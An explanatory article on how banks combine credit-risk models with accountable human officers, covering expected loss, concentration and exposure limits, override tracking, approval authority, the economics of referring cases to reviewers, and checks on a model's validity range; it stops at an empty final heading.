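# Who accepts the risk? Human sign-off on AI credit and exposure scores

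## What does a credit model estimate, and what is left for an officer to decide?

Credit scoring uses statistical models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, or fail to repay as agreed. Banks and other lenders use these models for consumer loans, mortgages, companies and trading partners, and some newer models use machine learning. Many lenders let the model's output decide small routine cases and send the rest to a named employee, the accountable officer, who has the authority to accept the risk and must answer for that decision.

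Risk acceptance is the decision to take on, keep or enlarge a credit exposure. Estimating the risk is a separate step that does not commit anyone to lend, although the estimate and the decision often appear on the same screen. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a method that processes input data into "quantitative estimates".

### Three numbers and their product

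Three numbers summarize most of what a lender wants to know about a loan's risk. The standard account of them is *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) from the Basel Committee, through which central banks and supervisors agree international standards for banks.

Probability of default (PD) is the estimated chance that a borrower defaults within a stated period, usually one year. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower owes at the moment of default. For a credit line, that means the sum already drawn plus whatever the borrower will probably draw before failing. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the exposure that the lender never gets back, once it has sold any collateral and pursued the debt. Multiplied together, they give the expected loss:

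expected loss = PD × LGD × EAD

Expected loss is an average that a single loan almost never produces, because the loan either costs the lender nothing or costs far more. The average becomes meaningful across thousands of loans and many years. Banks treat it as a cost of doing business and cover it through interest rates and provisions (sums set aside for bad loans). In some years, losses are well above the average. The Basel Committee calls the excess "unexpected loss", and banks hold capital against it.

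### From a score to a recommendation

A scoring model combines an applicant's characteristics, such as income, existing debts and payment history, into a score. *Evaluation de Techniques de Traitement des Refusés pour l'Octroi de Crédit*, a French paper on how lenders can deal with refused applicants in their data, describes the simplest way to use that score. The score S(x) is the estimated probability that an applicant with characteristics x will repay. The lender picks a cut-off s and grants the loan if S(x) ≥ s.

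When a bank lends to a company, it usually also assigns the borrower a grade. Banks that calculate their capital from their own risk estimates must follow the Basel Committee's *internal ratings-based (IRB) approach*, which requires at least seven grades for corporate borrowers who are not in default and one for those who are. Each grade's PD is a long-run average of its borrowers' one-year default rates. Consumer loans are grouped into pools of similar loans, each with its own PD, LGD and EAD.

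A probability of default (PD) of 3% means that about three of every hundred borrowers in the grade default in an average year. An officer cannot tell from that figure whether a particular applicant will be one of them.

The recommendation then comes from a rule that people have set for the grades, such as approving the first five grades up to a certain amount and declining the last. Whoever set the cut-off accepted in advance the risk of every case that clears it. Where an officer still decides case by case, the bank has chosen not to accept those risks as a group.

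### One loan, worked through

Suppose a hotel company asks for €200,000. The full amount would be outstanding at default, the PD is 3% and the LGD is 40%. Expected loss is 0.03 × 0.40 × €200,000 = €2,400.

To turn this into a recommendation the bank also needs to know what it stands to gain. Say a repaid loan earns €4,000 after the bank's own costs. A default costs 40% of €200,000, or €80,000. Expected profit is then

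0.97 × 4,000 − 0.03 × 80,000 = 3,880 − 2,400 = €1,480.

The figure is positive, so the recommendation is to approve. It would stay positive up to a PD of about 4.8%; at 5% the bank would expect to lose €200.

The bank limits its lending to hotels to €50 million and has already lent €49.9 million, so the officer declines the loan because it would exceed the limit. She does not dispute the 3%, the 40% or the €1,480. Another bank with room under its own hotel limit could approve the loan on the same figures, and neither bank would have made a mistake. Even a perfect estimate of this loan's risk would not have changed her decision, because it would not change the limit.

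The limit matters even when each loan is profitable in expectation, because borrowers in the same trade can default together. A hundred loans like this one have an expected loss of €240,000, whoever the borrowers are. If defaults are independent, the chance of ten or more in a year is below one in a thousand. Suppose instead that all hundred borrowers are hotels, and that 1% of hotels default in an ordinary year but 21% in a bad one, which comes one year in ten. The average is still 3% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21%), so the PD, the expected loss and the recommendation on each loan are unchanged. But in the bad year the bank should expect about 21 defaults and a loss of about €1.7 million.

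This is concentration risk, and loan-by-loan estimates cannot show it. The Basel Committee's capital formula, which uses PD, LGD and EAD, also omits it by design, because the capital for a loan depends only on that loan. The Committee judged that accounting for each bank's actual portfolio would be too complex for most banks and supervisors, and left concentration to separate supervisory review. Banks usually manage concentration by setting limits. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for banks in the EU, expects lenders to set limits for total credit risk, for groups of loans with shared characteristics and for single borrowers, according to the summary in the Open Risk Manual's *Credit Risk Appetite, Strategy and Credit Risk Limits*.

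### When the amount at risk moves with the market

Everyone knew how much was at stake in the hotel loan, but a bank that trades derivatives with a hedge fund can't know this in advance. A swap may be worth nothing to either side on the day they sign it. A year later, the fund may owe the bank €8 million, or the bank may owe the fund, depending on how interest rates have moved.

For these cases banks estimate potential future exposure (PFE), which is how large the exposure to a counterparty could become over a set period, at a chosen level of confidence, given the contract terms and the collateral. The Basel Committee's *Guidelines for counterparty credit risk management* (2024) describe the common method. The bank simulates many possible market paths, revalues its trades with the counterparty along each one, allows for collateral, and takes a high percentile of the results, typically the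 95th or 99th. A one-year PFE of €9 million at 95% means that the exposure is €9 million or less in 95 of every 100 simulated paths.

PFE measures how much could be at risk with a counterparty, and a separate estimate covers how likely the counterparty is to default. The bank compares the PFE with its limit for that counterparty. If the limit is €10 million and a new trade would raise the PFE to €11 million, somebody has to decide whether to refuse the trade, ask for more collateral or approve an exception.

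A percentile also doesn't show how large an exposure could become in more extreme markets, so an exposure within its PFE limit may still be one the bank should not carry. The failure of the investment firm Archegos Capital Management in March 2021 cost financial institutions more than $10 billion. The Basel Committee reports that the forecast PFE was less than a tenth of the losses when banks closed out the positions. One broker-dealer was more than $1 billion short of collateral where its PFE measure had projected no shortfall. The positions were large, concentrated and hard to sell quickly, and the models severely understated how that would affect prices. The Committee wants banks to set limits on stress-test results and on cruder measures, such as the gross market value of the trades, as well as on PFE, because any single measure misses some risks.

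### What else the estimate leaves out

Concentration is the clearest omission from a credit model. A related omission is risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk that the board has decided the bank should carry. Repayment data cannot show what risks a bank should take, so a cautious lender and an aggressive one can use the same model and set very different cut-offs.

Facts missing from the data, by contrast, affect the estimate itself. Suppose the hotel's largest corporate client cancelled its contract last week. The model used accounts that are six months old, so its 3% estimate is out of date. The Basel Committee observes that scoring models generally use "only a subset of available information", and requires enough human judgement to bring in what the models leave out. It accepts that mechanical procedures may avoid some of the idiosyncratic errors of judgement-based ratings, but notes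 that mechanical use of limited information also produces errors. The officer is therefore meant to add information that the model lacked. Marking the hotel down for high debt, when debt was already among the inputs, counts the same fact twice.

An officer can thus override a model (decide against its recommendation or grade) for two reasons, which look the same in a table of overrides. She may think the estimate is wrong, as with the cancelled contract, or she may think it is right and decline anyway, as with the industry limit. Later repayment data can test the first kind of decision but have little bearing on the second. If another bank makes a hotel loan and collects in full, that does not show that the limit was a mistake.

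An officer can also change the terms of the proposed loan, which the model takes as given. If the hotel pledges a property that brings the LGD down to 20%, expected profit rises from €1,480 to €2,680. If the bank lends half the amount, expected loss halves and exposure reaches the hotel limit without exceeding it. The Basel Committee similarly says of trading counterparties that the decision to take on a client may be a yes or a no, but the full credit decision ranges over how much exposure to allow and on what terms.

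Finally, the law may forbid a bank from making a loan that is profitable in expectation, for instance because the bank cannot establish where the applicant's money comes from. The EBA's *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* aim to bring lending practice into line with consumer protection and anti-money-laundering rules, as well as to keep credit quality high. A PD does not help determine whether a loan complies with those rules.

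### The officer, the model's owner and the senior manager

When a loan goes bad, people in the bank tend to ask who was responsible, and there are at least three candidates.

The accountable officer answers for accepting a particular risk on particular terms, given the information she had. She does so under delegated authority, a written limit on the amount and grade of risk she can accept.

The model's owner is responsible for the accuracy of its estimates. If borrowers in the grade with a predicted default rate of 3% have been defaulting at 6%, responsibility falls first on the owner and then on the officer. The owner's job title varies. The Basel Committee assigns the role to a credit risk control unit, which must be independent of the staff who bring in the loans and has ultimate responsibility for reviewing and changing the rating models. The Federal Reserve is less specific, but considers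 it sound practice to name the individuals responsible for each key activity, from development through validation to monitoring.

The senior manager answers to the supervisor for a whole function, such as credit risk, and may never see the hotel's file. He is concerned with whether the limits make sense, the officers are competent and the rating system works properly. The Basel Committee requires senior management to ensure the last of these on an ongoing basis. Delegation does not relieve him of these responsibilities. The Committee's guidance on trading counterparties encourages risk committees to delegate approvals, but leaves ultimate accountability for approvals and limit exceptions with those committees and senior management.

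Keeping the roles apart helps distinguish different kinds of failure. An officer who approved a loan based on a badly wrong PD that she had no reason to doubt has not failed in the same way as an officer who ignored the industry limit.

### Selective labels

Estimating risk is not fully separate from accepting it, because the estimates are built from data on past loans. A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem (the "label" is the outcome, repaid or defaulted). D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve.

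A credit model can fit its data well and still mislead if the data include only companies that officers approved. Suppose that for years a bank's officers lent to young companies only after seeing a signed order book, but nobody recorded the order books. The young companies that got loans defaulted at a rate of 3%, so a model fitted to the bank's records gives young companies in general a probability of default (PD) of 3%. If the bank then lets the model decide, young companies without orders also get loans, and they default far more often.

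A lender may have no repayment outcomes for most of its applicants. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses 2012 records from the US online lender LendingClub. Of 390,644 applications, 53,367 became loans, and 8,644 of those loans, or about 16%, defaulted. The other 337,277 applications have no repayment outcome. LendingClub made no loans to people with credit scores below 660, so any default rate quoted for them is extrapolated from people with higher scores.

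Lenders usually fill in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants with "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as reweighting or extrapolating from the cases the lender did observe. The result depends on how closely rejected applicants resemble accepted ones, which the lender's records cannot show.

Mansouri prefers to state the uncertainty openly. The analyst states a limit on how much the odds of default may differ between accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded characteristics, then reports the full range of risks consistent with that limit. If 10% of accepted applicants with a given profile defaulted, the limit might allow the odds for rejected applicants with that profile to be between half and twice as high. Their default rate would then be between about 5% and 18%. The analyst has to base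 the factor of two on something outside the data, either knowledge of the business or further outcomes.

Knowing more outcomes would narrow the range. In Mansouri's experiments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity when the method chose which ones to recover, compared with 16% when they were chosen at random. But he had hidden those outcomes for the test, from loans whose repayment was already known. A rejected applicant never got the loan, so there is no outcome to recover. To get one, the lender would have to lend to some of the people it would otherwise turn down, and someone would have to accept that risk.

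## Which cases go to an officer, and what must the officer record?

Most applications for credit cards and other unsecured consumer loans never reach an officer. A bank's criteria for selecting the rest determine how much of its lending a person judges case by case.

### The path of an application

When the hotel company applies for €200,000, the bank's software first checks the application against policy rules, which apply whatever the score. For instance, the company must be registered and must have made a profit in each of the last two years. Rules like these have to be specific. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Its booklet for examiners, *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026), criticizes a policy that asks only for a "reasonable" length of operating history. An officer would have to interpret that word, and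 software could not apply it at all. At this stage, the software should also identify applicants outside the model's validity range, whose scores may mean little.

If the company passes, the model estimates its PD, in this case 3%. The OCC's *Retail Lending*, another booklet for examiners, then lists four possible results for the application: automatic approval, automatic decline, a recommendation to approve or a recommendation to decline. Staff manually underwrite the applications that receive a recommendation. Secured loans usually need some manual underwriting because someone has to consider the collateral's value.

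A bank can also use scores to decide which cases to refer. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of the US deposit insurer's manual on credit card lending, describes "cut-off bands", ranges of scores in which a person also reviews the application. These bands usually lie around the cut-off, where approving and declining look about equally good.

The officer reads the file, looks for information the model lacked and makes a decision, in which she may change the terms. Her decision is final if the loan falls within her delegated authority. Otherwise she sends the loan to a second approver with her recommendation, and the largest or riskiest loans go on to a credit committee. The OCC notes that boards generally review any commercial loan large enough to damage the bank's finances if the borrower defaults.

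Automatic approvals also rely on delegated authority. The OCC expects managers at the appropriate level to approve the criteria the software applies, and it expects a clear audit trail of the approval process.

### Who can approve how much

Banks rarely publish their approval limits, but some Indian banks do. Under Canara Bank's *Maximum Credit sanctioning powers to various authorities*, the manager of a small branch can approve up to 2.5 million rupees and the manager of a large branch up to 7.5 million. A chief manager can approve up to 30 million, an executive director's committee up to 2 billion, and a committee of the board up to 8 billion. Anything larger goes to the board's management committee. These maximums vary with the borrower's risk rating, the security and the type of credit.

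The next table illustrates how a bank might combine amount and grade. It does not reproduce any bank's policy. Each amount is the largest total exposure to one borrower that the approver can accept.

| Approver | PD below 1.5% | PD 1.5% to 5% | PD above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | €100,000 | none | none |
| One officer | €500,000 | €250,000 | €50,000 |
| Officer and second approver | €2 million | €1 million | €250,000 |
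| Credit committee | €10 million | €5 million | €1 million |
| Board | above €10 million | above €5 million | above €1 million |

One officer can approve the hotel's request for €200,000 if its probability of default (PD) is 3%. If the hotel already owes the bank €100,000, the total exposure is €300,000 and she needs a second approver. She also needs one for the €200,000 alone if the PD is 6%.

Limits on total exposure stop staff from splitting a large loan into several small ones. A company could still borrow through its subsidiaries, so Bank of Baroda's *Discretionary lending Powers of Corporate Office Level Credit Committees* also caps exposure to a whole corporate group at 100 to 800 crore rupees (1 to 8 billion), depending on the committee.

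Any table that depends on the grade has a loophole. Suppose the model gives the hotel a PD of 6% and the officer, who knows the owners, thinks 3% is right. If the bank used her figure in the table, she could approve the loan alone when it would otherwise need a colleague's consent. The bank can prevent this by basing her authority on the worse of the two grades.

The OCC does not recommend a particular mix of individual and committee approval. One officer decides faster and is clearly accountable, but may lack the knowledge or ethics that her approval limit requires. Committees pool their members' knowledge but are somewhat slower and less accountable. Adding an approver whose main goal is credit quality can make the process more objective. *Delegation of Authority*, a rule from the Saudi central bank (SAMA), calls for periodic reviews of who holds what authority and a system to detect misuse.

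### Counting overrides

In a low-side override, an officer approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off, and in a high-side override, the officer declines one who scored above it. These definitions apply when a higher score means a safer borrower. On a probability of default (PD) scale, a higher number means a riskier borrower, so a low-side override is the approval of someone whose PD is above the cut-off.

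The fullest official advice on tracking overrides comes from the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of 17 April, rescinded it along with the appendix that contained the detail. A bank can still use the rescinded definitions to count overrides.

The OCC classified overrides by reason. A policy override follows a special rule that management has made for certain kinds of application, as when the officer declines the hotel because the industry limit is full. An informational override relies on facts that the model lacks, such as large deposits at the bank or a contract that the hotel's largest client has cancelled. An intuitive override relies on "gut feeling".

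The OCC asked banks for a special report that tracked all overrides by reason, so that management could check whether the overrides complied with policy and how the loans performed. If many informational overrides are based on the same fact, the model may need that fact as an input. The OCC also asked banks to set maximum override rates and phase out overrides they could not show to be effective.

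The rates depend heavily on what the bank counts. In the OCC's definition, the high-side rate is the number of declines above the cut-off divided by the number of applicants who scored above it. The low-side rate is the number of approvals below the cut-off divided by the number of applicants who scored below it. Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants and refers scores from 190 to 210 to its officers:

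| Score | Applicants | Approved | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 210 | 6,500 | 6,175 | 325 |
| 190 to 210 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Below 190 | 2,500 | 75 | 2,425 |

The high-side rate is 325 / 6,500, or 5%. Banks with a referral band commonly left the band out of the count, which here would give a low-side rate of 75 / 2,500, or 3%. The OCC considered this inappropriate and recommended treating the top of the band as the cut-off. That makes the low-side rate 675 / 3,500, or 19%.

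The higher figure overstates how often officers disagreed with the model, because the bank had asked them to decide the cases in the band. But it keeps the 600 marginal loans in the report, so the bank can see how they perform.

The difference could matter in an examination. BankersOnline, a trade site, once told a reader that OCC examiners were said to use an override rate of 10% as a guideline, although their written procedures did not mention one. The bank in the example would be well under 10% by one count and nearly 20% by the other. The OCC said that a reasonable rate depends on the product, whether the model decides or only advises, and how far the bank has moved from judgement to automation.

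The FDIC regards a high volume of overrides as equivalent to having no cut-off, because the bank can no longer tell how well its scoring works. Supervisors also worried that frequent overrides could lead to discrimination. An OCC official warned in American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* that they could lead a bank to apply its criteria unevenly. The OCC told examiners to compare applicants whom officers had approved by override with declined applicants from legally protected groups who had similar scores.

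Because of selective labels, even a careful override report covers the results of only low-side overrides. The bank cannot tell from the report whether a high-side override avoided a default or turned away a good customer.

### The sign-off record

According to the OCC, its examiners check whether a bank had enough documentation and analysis to make an informed credit decision and whether the approver had enough authority. The OCC says a retail credit file typically contains the application, the borrower's financial information, the credit assessment, internal memorandums and records of contact with the customer. An officer who decides with a model's help needs to record more than this, or nobody can later reconstruct what she saw when she decided.

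Suppose she lends the hotel half of what it asked for. A useful record would look like this:

| Field | Entry for the hotel loan | What it allows later |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Corporate PD model 4.2, run on 3 March | Reproducing the PD after the model has changed |
| Inputs | Accounts to 30 September, with each value the model used | Telling a data error from a model error |
| Recommendation | PD 3%, LGD 40%, approve €200,000 | Measuring how far the officer departed from it |
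| Reason for referral | PD within the referral band | Checking that the right cases reach officers |
| Officer's reasons | Informational: largest client cancelled its contract in February; letter on file | Comparing repayment by type of reason |
| Decision and conditions | Approve €100,000 if the hotel pledges its property | Checking the pledge before the bank pays out |
| Authority used | Officer's own limit of €250,000 for this grade; total exposure €100,000; name and date | Confirming that she could accept the risk alone |

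The bank should store the input values themselves, not just a link to the customer database, because next year's accounts will replace the figures there. With the values on file, a reviewer can also check whether the officer double-counted a fact, such as high debt, that the model had already taken into account.

The reason for an override needs both a code and a sentence. Codes let the bank count overrides, but a code like "informational" does not identify the specific fact behind one, such as a cancelled contract. If the bank whose officers looked at young companies' order books had recorded what the order books showed this way, its analysts could have used that information when they built the model.

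Declined applications also need a record. A Pennsylvania statute on credit unions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a credit committee to list both approved and disapproved loans in its minutes.

### When a referral is worth its cost

Reviews take time and officers make mistakes, so a bank can refer too many cases as well as too few. The theory of which cases to refer began in pattern recognition, where C. K. Chow analysed in 1970 how a machine should trade errors against rejections, the cases it declines to classify. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives his rule for two classes. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a rejection as a loss of c, the machine should classify a case only when the probability of one class is above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it classifies cases whose probability of belonging to a given class is above 80% or below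 20%, and refers the rest.

In lending, the two errors have very different costs. For the hotel loan, approving a defaulter costs €80,000 and declining a good payer costs €4,000. For a PD of p, the expected cost of error is therefore €80,000p for automatic approval and €4,000(1 − p) for automatic decline. Without review, the break-even PD is where these costs are equal, at p = 4,000 / 84,000, or 4.76%.

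Suppose referring the case costs the bank €150. By Chow's reasoning, the bank should refer it whenever both automatic decisions have an expected cost above €150, which is true for every PD from 0.19% to 96.25%. Almost every application would then go to an officer, which would be sensible only if the officer always made the right decision.

A real officer approves some borrowers who will default and declines some who would have repaid. Suppose she approves 50% of future defaulters and declines 10% of good payers. The expected profits are:

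automatic approval: 4,000(1 − p) − 80,000p = 4,000 − 84,000p

referral: 0.9 × 4,000(1 − p) − 0.5 × 80,000p − 150 = 3,450 − 43,600p

automatic decline: 0

Referral beats automatic approval when p is above 550 / 40,400, or 1.4%. It beats automatic decline when p is below 3,450 / 43,600, or 7.9%. Cases with p between 1.4% and 7.9% are therefore worth referring to the officer.

| PD | Approve automatically | Refer | Best choice |
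|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €3,160 | €3,014 | Approve |
| 3% | €1,480 | €2,142 | Refer |
| 5% | −€200 | €1,270 | Refer |
| 7% | −€1,880 | €398 | Refer |
| 10% | −€4,400 | −€910 | Decline |

An officer who approves 80% of good payers and 80% of future defaulters cannot tell them apart. Referring a case to her is worth 3,050 − 67,200p. That beats automatic decline only when p is below 4.5% and automatic approval only when p is above 5.7%, so no case is worth referring to her. Even if her reviews were free, the bank would gain nothing from them.

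The quantity that matters is the gap between the two approval rates. Referral gains most at the break-even PD of 4.76%, and the gain there is

3,810 × (share of good payers approved − share of defaulters approved) − 150.

For the better officer, the gap is 40 percentage points and the gain is €1,374. If the gap were less than about 4 points, the review would not cover its cost.

Loan size matters just as much. If the hotel wanted €20,000 on the same terms, profits and losses would shrink to a tenth, but the review would still cost €150. Even with the better officer, the band would then run only from 4.70% to 4.82%, so lenders have good reason to automate small loans.

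The calculation counts every good payer she declines as a mistake, so it suits her judgements about repayment but not declines she makes because the hotel limit is full.

It also relies on accurate PDs. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed full knowledge of the probabilities, and that his rule performs poorly when the estimates contain significant errors. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) also considers the rule unsuitable for probabilities estimated from data. In an FDIC example, a credit bureau's chart predicts that 1 in 20 consumers with a certain score will become bad accounts, but the bank finds that 5 in 20 do. On the hotel loan's figures, the bank should send an application with a 5% PD to an officer but automatically decline one with a 25% PD, since reviewing it would only add cost.

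### Do the officer's error rates change with the PD?

The officer sees the PD before she decides, so her error rates probably vary with it, though we have so far assumed that they don't. The next table compares three officers who perform equally well on cases with mid-range PDs. Each entry gives the share of future defaulters the officer approves, followed by the share of good payers she declines.

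| Officer | PD below 3% | PD 3% to 6% | PD above 6% | Cases worth referring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error rates | 50%, 10% | 50%, 10% | 50%, 10% | 1.4% to 7.9% |
| More cautious as PD rises | 70%, 5% | 50%, 10% | 30%, 25% | 1.4% to 10.6% |
| Mostly follows the PD | 95%, 2% | 50%, 10% | 20%, 70% | 3.0% to 6.1% |

The officer who adds caution as the risk rises is worth consulting on a much wider range of loans than the officer who mostly follows the PD, because the second officer approves nearly everybody with a PD below 3% and turns away most good payers with a PD above 6%. Each edge of the range depends only on the officer's error rates near that edge, so her average error rate over all cases is the wrong figure to use.

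An average can even make a useless review look valuable. Suppose officers review 5,000 applications with a PD of 2% and 5,000 with a PD of 8%, and both PDs are accurate. They approve 95% of the safer applications and 25% of the riskier ones, choosing at random within each group. They then approve 195 of the 500 future defaulters, or 39%, and decline 3,695 of the 9,500 good payers, also 39%. With those two rates, the formula gives a referral range of 3.4% to 6.8% PD. But the reviews add no information to the PD, and each one costs the bank €150.

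A bank should therefore estimate the error rates separately for each range of PDs.

### Learning to defer

An officer's accuracy may depend on more than PD. For example, she may know the hotel business well but know little about software companies. "Learning to defer", the successor to Chow's approach, lets the referral rule reflect such differences. Madras and colleagues introduced the problem in 2018. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), its main novelty is that the cost function includes the human expert's own decisions.

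For the hotel loan, let x stand for everything recorded about the applicant. Let a(x) be the chance that the officer approves such an applicant who will default, and b(x) the chance that she declines one who would repay. The expected cost of referral is then

150 + 80,000 × p(x) × a(x) + 4,000 × (1 − p(x)) × b(x).

The bank refers a case to the officer if doing so costs less than the better automatic decision. Two companies with the same PD can therefore be handled differently. The hotel's case may go to the officer, while the bank decides the software company's case automatically because her judgement would add nothing.

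Some methods train the predictor and the referral rule together. Others, which *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) calls "post-hoc", keep an existing model and train only the referral rule. Post-hoc methods seem better suited to banks because joint training might make the model less accurate on the cases that usually go to officers, and they also use the model's PDs for pricing and capital.

A bank that assumes its officers are always right risks referring too many cases to them. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, compared two policies using a simulated reviewer who was correct only 70% of the time. The policy designed for a perfect reviewer referred 44.0% of cases, at a cost of 1.994 on the study's scale. The policy that accounted for the reviewer's true accuracy referred 36.8%, at a cost of 1.563, but its final accuracy was still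 only 84.2%.

In the same study, the more elaborate method was not always better. At the main setting, Chow's rule cost 0.416 and the study's own method cost 0.567. When a missed case cost only 5 units, review with the study's method cost slightly more overall than full automation.

Learning a(x) and b(x) is the hardest part for a lender. The OCC observed in 1997 that a new borrower's creditworthiness generally takes up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent. By then the officer may have changed jobs, and the bank will have outcomes only for applicants who got a loan.

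Finally, the €150 cost of a review is not constant. Officers can review only a limited number of cases, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* treats the cost of referral as varying with the experts' workload. If reviewing the hotel in a busy week displaces another review that would have gained the bank €850, the hotel's review effectively costs €1,000. With the better officer and constant error rates, the band then narrows to PDs between 3.5% and 6.0%. A bank that is short of officers should send them the cases nearest 4.76% first and leave the edges of the band to the software.

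## When is a case outside the range in which the model is valid?

A model's validity range is the set of inputs, and combinations of inputs, for which the bank has shown that the model works. The bank has to set this range in advance because the model will calculate a result from whatever numbers it receives. A corporate PD model, for example, will produce a figure for a charity, a shipping company or a hotel whose turnover someone entered with three extra zeros.

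A case outside the model's valid range is different from a borderline case. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) describes a common distinction between uncertainty from random outcomes and uncertainty from limited knowledge. An ordinary hotel's PD of 5% rests on data from many similar hotels, so only the outcome is uncertain. But if a model built on hotels and shops gives a shipping company a PD of 1%, the figure itself is in doubt. A referral band around a cut-off near 5% would send the hotel to an officer but not the shipping company.

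### Setting the range

A model is approved for a specific product, country and type of borrower. The Federal Reserve advises developers to begin with a clear statement of purpose and warns that using a model beyond that purpose adds uncertainty and risk. A bank that wants to use its model in a new country should therefore analyse that use first, even if the accounts there have the same line items.

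The development data then determine the limits for each input. The smallest and largest values make poor limits, because one company with a turnover of €400 million does not show that the model works for companies of that size. A bank can use the 1st and 99th percentiles instead, and narrow them where there are too few defaults to test the PD. An invented set of checks for the hotel's bank might look like this:

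| Check | Valid range | If the case falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Term loans | Withhold the PD and send to an officer |
| Country | Spain and Portugal | Withhold the PD and send to an officer |
| Borrower type | Companies with two years of accounts | Withhold the PD and send to an officer |
| Turnover | €0.5 million to €50 million | Widen the margin up to €60 million; withhold the PD beyond that |
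| Staff costs | Zero or more | Reject the input and ask for a correction |
| Legal form | The five codes in the development data | Reject a mistyped code; withhold the PD for a new legal form |
| Missing values | At most 2 of 12 inputs | Withhold the PD and ask for the figures |
| Age of accounts | Up to 12 months | Widen the margin up to 18 months; then ask for new accounts |

Widening the margin means keeping the PD but adding a safety allowance. If the hotel has a turnover of €55 million and a PD of 3%, the software might apply the approval limits as if the PD were 6%. The €200,000 loan would then need a second approver. When the bank has no basis for any figure, it should withhold the PD and let the officer assess the loan without it.

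The software has to count missing values before it fills them in. Many models replace a missing figure with the average, so a company with almost no data looks like a typical one.

Withheld scores are common in consumer lending. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025), written for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, implies that about 12.5% of American adults had no credit score in December 2020. About 5.9% had a record with no recent activity ("stale"), 3.9% had too little payment history ("insufficient") and 2.7% had no record at all. Each scoring model has its own proprietary definition of "stale" and "insufficient", so a different model might have scored some of these people.

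### Ordinary values in a strange combination

Limits on single inputs miss many unusual cases. Suppose the model uses turnover and staff costs, both standardised so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Their correlation in the development data is 0.9, because companies with higher sales usually pay more in wages. An applicant has turnover of +1.5 and staff costs of −1.5. If the inputs are normally distributed, about 13% of companies are at least that far from the average on each input taken separately, so no sensible limit on a single input would stop this applicant.

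The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the average after allowing for correlation. For two standardised inputs x and y with correlation r, its square is

D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²).

For the applicant this gives

D² = (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45.

If the two inputs are jointly normal, 99% of cases have a D² below 9.21, and fewer than one in a billion reach 45. A company at +1.5 on both inputs has a D² of only 2.4. The applicant's D² is much higher because its inputs are 3 apart. With a correlation of 0.9, turnover minus staff costs has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so a gap of 3 is 6.7 standard deviations.

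An applicant may be far from the model's training data because it is an unusual business, such as a hotel that hires its staff through an agency, or because someone mistyped or invented the turnover. The distance is the same in each case, so a person has to look at the accounts to find the reason.

A 99% cut-off also flags about 1% of ordinary applicants. The cut-off has to rise with the number of inputs, and is 37.6 for twenty. Credit data are rarely normally distributed, since incomes and debts have long tails, so a bank does better to compute D² for past cases it left out when calculating the averages and correlations, and use the 99th percentile of those values as the cut-off. Even then, if the data consist of large hotels and tiny shops, a medium-sized company could be close to the overall average but unlike any past case. Measuring the distance to the nearest past cases would catch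 it.

Researchers call this problem out-of-distribution detection. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) compares a new method for large pretrained models of tabular data with 15 existing signals, including Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances, at a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%. One of its 14 datasets concerns credit default. The study also sorts changes in the data by their effect on accuracy, from catastrophic to benign. This distinction matters to a lender because an unusual applicant may still have an accurate PD. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that many detectors suit only neural networks that process images or text. A bank should therefore test a detector on its own loans and check whether the PDs of flagged cases are less accurate.

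### Logistic regression and trees outside their data

How a model goes wrong outside the range depends on its type. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get the logarithm of the odds of default, and it keeps applying the same weights past the last observation. A decision tree divides borrowers into groups and gives each group its observed default rate, so everyone beyond the last split gets the same PD.

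Suppose the companies in the development data had debts of up to six times their annual profit. A logistic regression gives the log-odds of default as −5 + 0.5 × (debt / profit). The decision tree's last group, companies with debts above five times profit, has a default rate of 10%.

| Debt / annual profit | Logistic regression | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9% | 3% |
| 6 | 11.9% | 10% |
| 12 | 73% | 10% |
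| 20 | 99% | 10% |

No data support either column beyond 6. The tree's figures look more dangerous here, because a company that owes twenty times its profit gets the same PD as one that owes six. But logistic regression can be too optimistic when a higher value of an input lowers the PD. If a company holds more cash than any in the data, the regression may give it a PD close to zero, even if it borrowed the cash last week. The tree would give it the default rate of the group with the most cash. Random forests and boosted trees, which combine many trees, also give a constant PD beyond their outermost splits.

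Unusual combinations of inputs cause a different problem. When two inputs nearly always move together, a regression can estimate their joint effect well but their separate effects poorly. In linear regression, and roughly so in logistic regression, the part of an estimate's variance that comes from the input weights is proportional to D². For the applicant at +1.5 and −1.5, that part is 19 times as large as for the company at +1.5 on both. A bank can use this figure to widen the margin, but it does not account for the chance that the relationship is not a straight line. A tree may group the applicant by turnover alone. Several trees can give similar PDs even though none of them had data on such companies, so the similarity is weak evidence that the PD is right.

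### Thin credit files

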